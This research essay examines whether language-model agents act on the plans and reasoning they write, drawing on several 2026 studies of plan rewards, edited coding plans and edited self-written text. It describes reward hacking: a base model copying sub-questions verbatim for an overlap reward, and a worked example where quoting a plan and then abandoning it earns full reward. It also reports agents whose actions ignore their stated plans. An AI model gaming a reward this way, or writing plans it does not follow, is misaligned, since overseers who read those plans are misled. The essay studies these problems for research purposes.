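Removing the plan reward lowered the share of correct answers on multi-search questions from 37.0% to 35.3% for a 3-billion-parameter base model, and from 36.9% to 34.4% for the instruction-tuned version. The threshold of 0.25 mattered more. Without it, when the reward was the overlap score S itself, the base model began copying its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning, and training collapsed around step 90. With the threshold, copying still earns the full reward, but so does a moderate overlap. Raising the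 threshold to 0.5 lowered average accuracy over all seven question sets from 43.0% to 42.0%, and raising it to 0.75 lowered it to 41.6%.

The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the plan guided the searches. The plan reward applies only to wrong answers, so it can also help by providing a training signal in groups where every rollout fails. Nor does the formula include the search queries. Suppose a planned step reads "Find flights to Lisbon for two people". Counting whole words as tokens, and assuming that every step scores the same, two possible lines of reasoning would earn:

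| Reasoning for the step | Overlap | Plan reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Checking air fares for a couple" | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| "The plan is to find flights to Lisbon for two people but I will search for hotels instead" | 0.56 | 1 |

An agent that follows its plan but paraphrases it earns less reward than one that quotes the plan and then abandons it. If the final answer is correct, the plan reward doesn't apply, whether or not the agent followed its plan.

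In one of Qian and colleagues' failed runs, the model similarly wrote correctly formatted plans but followed them with generic reasoning unrelated to the sub-questions. They had trained this instruction-tuned model without first having it imitate examples. With the imitation stage, models of 3 to 14 billion parameters learned to plan, and all 12 answered more multi-search questions correctly than with a similar method without plans. The average gain was 5.3 points, though the imitation stage may account for some of it. The team did not test whether editing a plan changed the searches.

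### Changing the plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *From Plan to Action*. They gave coding agents different plans for fixing software bugs and analysed 21,120 attempts by four models. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch.

When the plan left out the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, often reproduced the bug anyway. They did so less consistently than with no plan, so the edited plan had some effect. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight to the patch, as the new plan required, but it also tended to do this without a plan. Someone relying on the reordered plan would therefore have mispredicted what Devstral-small did next,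 and the plan matched DeepSeek-V3's behavior partly because the model already tended to act that way.

The plans did help, since every model solved fewer problems without one. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success and made DeepSeek-V3 follow it more closely, which fits the team's suggestion that a plan loses influence as the agent's history grows. But people wrote these plans, and an agent might follow its own plan more faithfully.

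Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited text that the models had written themselves. The texts were grading rubrics, fact-checking questions, table queries and step-by-step traces of a program, not plans of action. For each text, a fixed rule determines the answer that follows from it. The team first checked whether a model's answer agreed with its own text, then edited the text and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across 12 models, requiring agreement after the edit as well lowered the score by about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. Some individual results were:

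| Model and task | Agreed before the edit | Agreed before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, grading with a rubric | 70% | 64% |
| Qwen3 32B, predicting a program's output | 66% | 24% |
| Qwen3 235B, predicting a program's output | 74% | 16% |

Somov and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its text when it needs that text to work out the answer, such as when it must add up the points in a rubric. A model that is good at code can compute the output directly from the program and ignore the edited trace. If the same is true of plans, a more capable agent could have less need to follow the plan it wrote. However, the team disabled the Qwen3 models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

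Much of the gap disappeared when the model had to pass its text to a program that computed the answer, with less than 3 points remaining in most cases. This is a good reason to have a separate program execute a plan if people will rely on reading it.

Training models to follow the edits was less reliable. On rubric grading, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for agreement both before and after the edit from 52% to 73%. On fact-checking, that score went from 31% to 29%, even though agreement before the edit rose from 72% to 93%. A model can therefore become much more consistent with its own text without relying on it more, and a word-overlap reward measures only consistency.

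None of these experiments tests whether a structural reward changes how well a plan predicts the agent's actions. To find out, a team could train one copy of a model with the plan reward and another on outcomes alone, then change "search for hotels" to "search for hostels" in both copies' plans. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for reasoning steps, which replaces one step with a contradictory one and reruns the agent from there. The team would also need control texts, because adding a plan changes the length and layout of the text as well as its content. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), which compares a model's internal activity with and without a plan in its history, notes this problem and recommends shuffled plans and filler of equal length to isolate the effect of the content. If the copy trained on the plan reward searched for hostels less often than the other copy, the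 reward would have made its plans less useful to readers.
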